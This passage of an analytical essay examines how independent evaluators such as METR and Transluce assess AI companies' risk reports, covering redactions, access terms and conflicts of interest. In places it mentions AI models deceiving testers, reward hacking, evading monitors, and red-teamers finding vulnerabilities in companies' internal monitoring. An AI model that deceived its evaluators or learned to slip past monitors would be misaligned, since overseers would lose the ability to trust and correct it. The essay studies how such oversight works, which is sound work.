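| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
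| The same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Readers who don't trust METR's judgement can rely only on the published analyses, which are consistent with both almost no speed-up and nearly a tripling. METR's staff used the hidden evidence to narrow this range, but they did not all agree. Readers are even less able to check the staff's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, because part of the evidence METR used to compare the possible causes is hidden.

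METR disclosed the gaps carefully, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss and a note that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The note is valuable because it shows readers that they have to trust METR to interpret the evidence well, as well as to copy it correctly. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

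METR could help readers further by stating what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone. If that estimate had been 1.5 and the full evidence raised it to 2, readers would know how much the redacted evidence had changed the result. If both estimates were 2, the redactions would matter much less. Anthropic might object that even this reveals something, but a competitor would learn very little from one extra number.

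METR also had to trust Anthropic for some of the data, including the unreleased models' test scores, because it neither asked for nor received access to those models. It would have used a false score in its analysis unless the score conflicted with something else it saw, such as the interviews. METR therefore vouches for its interpretation of the records more strongly than for the records themselves.

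Most people will see even less than METR published. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, states that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR compared the current rate with the rate over a period of about a year and a half, and only for well-specified tasks.

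### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies publicly called for embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside a company with access to its systems. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff, full control over what they write, and protection from retaliation if their findings are unflattering. They also wanted companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and some people with a professional interest in the terms, such as Jacob Steinhardt,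 who runs the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and a member of METR's policy staff.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It described the access as "employee-like" and hoped the evaluators would come to understand its systems as well as the company does. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

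This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier terms. In March, Anthropic had a general right to veto the review, and METR wrote that it hoped to limit companies to redactions in future.

OpenAI made a narrower agreement with Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

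| | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and others | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Time | Not specified | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Six weeks |
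| Control of conclusions | Evaluator | METR | Transluce |
| Permitted redactions | Only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, within a time limit | Certain sensitive findings; for the November assessment, any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | No special restriction | METR published conclusions that drew on their test scores | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
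| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None for the November assessment, but free tokens | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit in Transluce's agreement. Companies use new models internally before the public can, and a research model powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an unreleased model had deceived its testers. A favourable report about released models would not rule out such a finding, so readers should not take it as reassurance about OpenAI as a whole. That inference would be the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warned about.

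The agreement partly makes up for this by having Transluce give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Committee members can compare the full report with the public one and ask OpenAI about anything missing. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The public still has to rely on the committee to act, but a company has a harder time ignoring a finding that its overseers have in writing.

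Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI approved. This helps readers spot a narrow investigation. If OpenAI refused the transcripts for one model, for example, readers could see that the conclusions about that model depended on less evidence.

Some evaluators test a safeguard directly instead of assessing a company's account of it. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. That project was published in March. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did similar work at OpenAI, published in October, with similar results. A successful attack is strong evidence that a monitor is vulnerable because it doesn't rely on the company's description of the monitor. Failing to break a monitor in three weeks would be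 much weaker evidence that it is secure.

### Why companies want to control publication

Anthropic says it does not publish everything its evaluators see because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions for the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

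Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to assess. If rapid progress is dangerous, keeping a method for faster progress from competitors could make everyone safer. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, so commercial interest alone would lead it to redact the same passages. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

The reason also applies much better to some evidence than to other evidence. A description of how AI helped improve a training method could clearly be useful to a competitor. Examples of a monitor missing a model's bad behaviour would hardly help anyone train a better model. They might help an attacker, or a future model that learned from them how to avoid detection, but that danger should mostly pass once Anthropic has fixed the weakness. Anthropic could reasonably withhold such examples for a few months and then publish them. The open letter proposes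 a time limit on the redaction process, but a passage redacted within that limit could still remain secret forever.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that evaluators should behave more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. She thinks they cannot at present simply verify companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators published much more, outsiders would still have to trust that they were not lying, but could form their own view of difficult judgements.

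Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could tell which evaluators do good work, so it would be harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

She accepts that complete openness is impossible. For the Hugging Face report, she and her colleagues described their methods but did not publish their prompts. Still, she believes that a careful reader's interpretation of that report "is about as good as mine". Careful readers of the November assessment, which METR published about ten weeks after the Hugging Face report, cannot interpret it as well as METR can.

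Cotra's argument does not remove the difficulty that evaluators who have to negotiate for access can't easily get both good evidence and the freedom to publish it. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, perhaps because Anthropic could decide afterwards what the public would see. If it had known that everything would be published, it might have shared much less, and METR would then have written a more open report based on worse evidence.

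A legal right of access would change this bargain, because a company could no longer turn away evaluators who demand openness. Someone other than the company could also decide on disputed redactions, as the CJEU requires when a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the agreements with METR and Transluce, the company under review still has a large say in what becomes public.

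### How much an endorsement is worth

An endorsement is informative only if the evaluator would have refused to give it to a bad report. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 risk reports are seriously misleading. A strict evaluator approves 95% of the sound reports and 20% of the misleading ones. A friendly evaluator approves the same share of sound reports but 80% of the misleading ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the choice of evaluator matters:

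| Arrangement | Sound reports approved, of 900 | Misleading reports approved, of 100 | Share of approved reports that are misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict evaluator | 855 | 20 | 2% |
| One friendly evaluator | 855 | 80 | 9% |
| Up to three strict evaluators, until one approves | 900 | 49 | 5% |

Without any evaluator, 10% of the reports are misleading, so approval from the friendly evaluator tells readers almost nothing. The last row shows what can happen when a company asks several evaluators and vetoes the reviews it dislikes. Each evaluator is strict, and yet the endorsement loses much of its value. (The calculation assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same problems, asking more of them makes less difference.)

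In March, Anthropic could veto METR's review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This was an important protection, because a veto does much more damage when the public doesn't know that a review exists. If no review had appeared, people would have known it was missing and could have asked why.

METR's record suggests that it is closer to the strict evaluator. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October METR criticised Anthropic's monitoring, and in November it criticised the company's estimate of the speed-up. But it agreed with Anthropic in the March, October and November reviews that the risk was low or very low, perhaps because the risk really was low. METR's willingness to criticise the reasoning is good evidence of independence, but nobody has seen what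 it would do if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and the company disagreed.

Payment is the easiest conflict of interest to remove. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from AI companies. It does use their products for free, and states on its website that companies have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A company could withdraw its free tokens, although METR could presumably buy some with its own funding.

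Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio. The open letter would rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, which is worth checking for any consulting firm. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

The selection of evaluators is harder to deal with. Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, since the staff will see valuable secrets. But a company could use the same power to exclude a persistent critic, and the public might never hear of it. Transluce could reduce this risk by reporting how many of its proposed staff OpenAI rejected, and on which of the three grounds.

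Continued access is probably the strongest pressure on outside evaluators, because only OpenAI can let someone read its transcripts, and money from elsewhere can't replace that. The METR and Redwood investigators admitted that concern about future access had affected some of their judgement calls on the Hugging Face report. Transluce is in a similar position. It and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce has to write a frank report on the pilot while negotiating for further access. If OpenAI agreed to the terms of the second assessment before seeing the first report, Transluce would have less to lose by criticising OpenAI.
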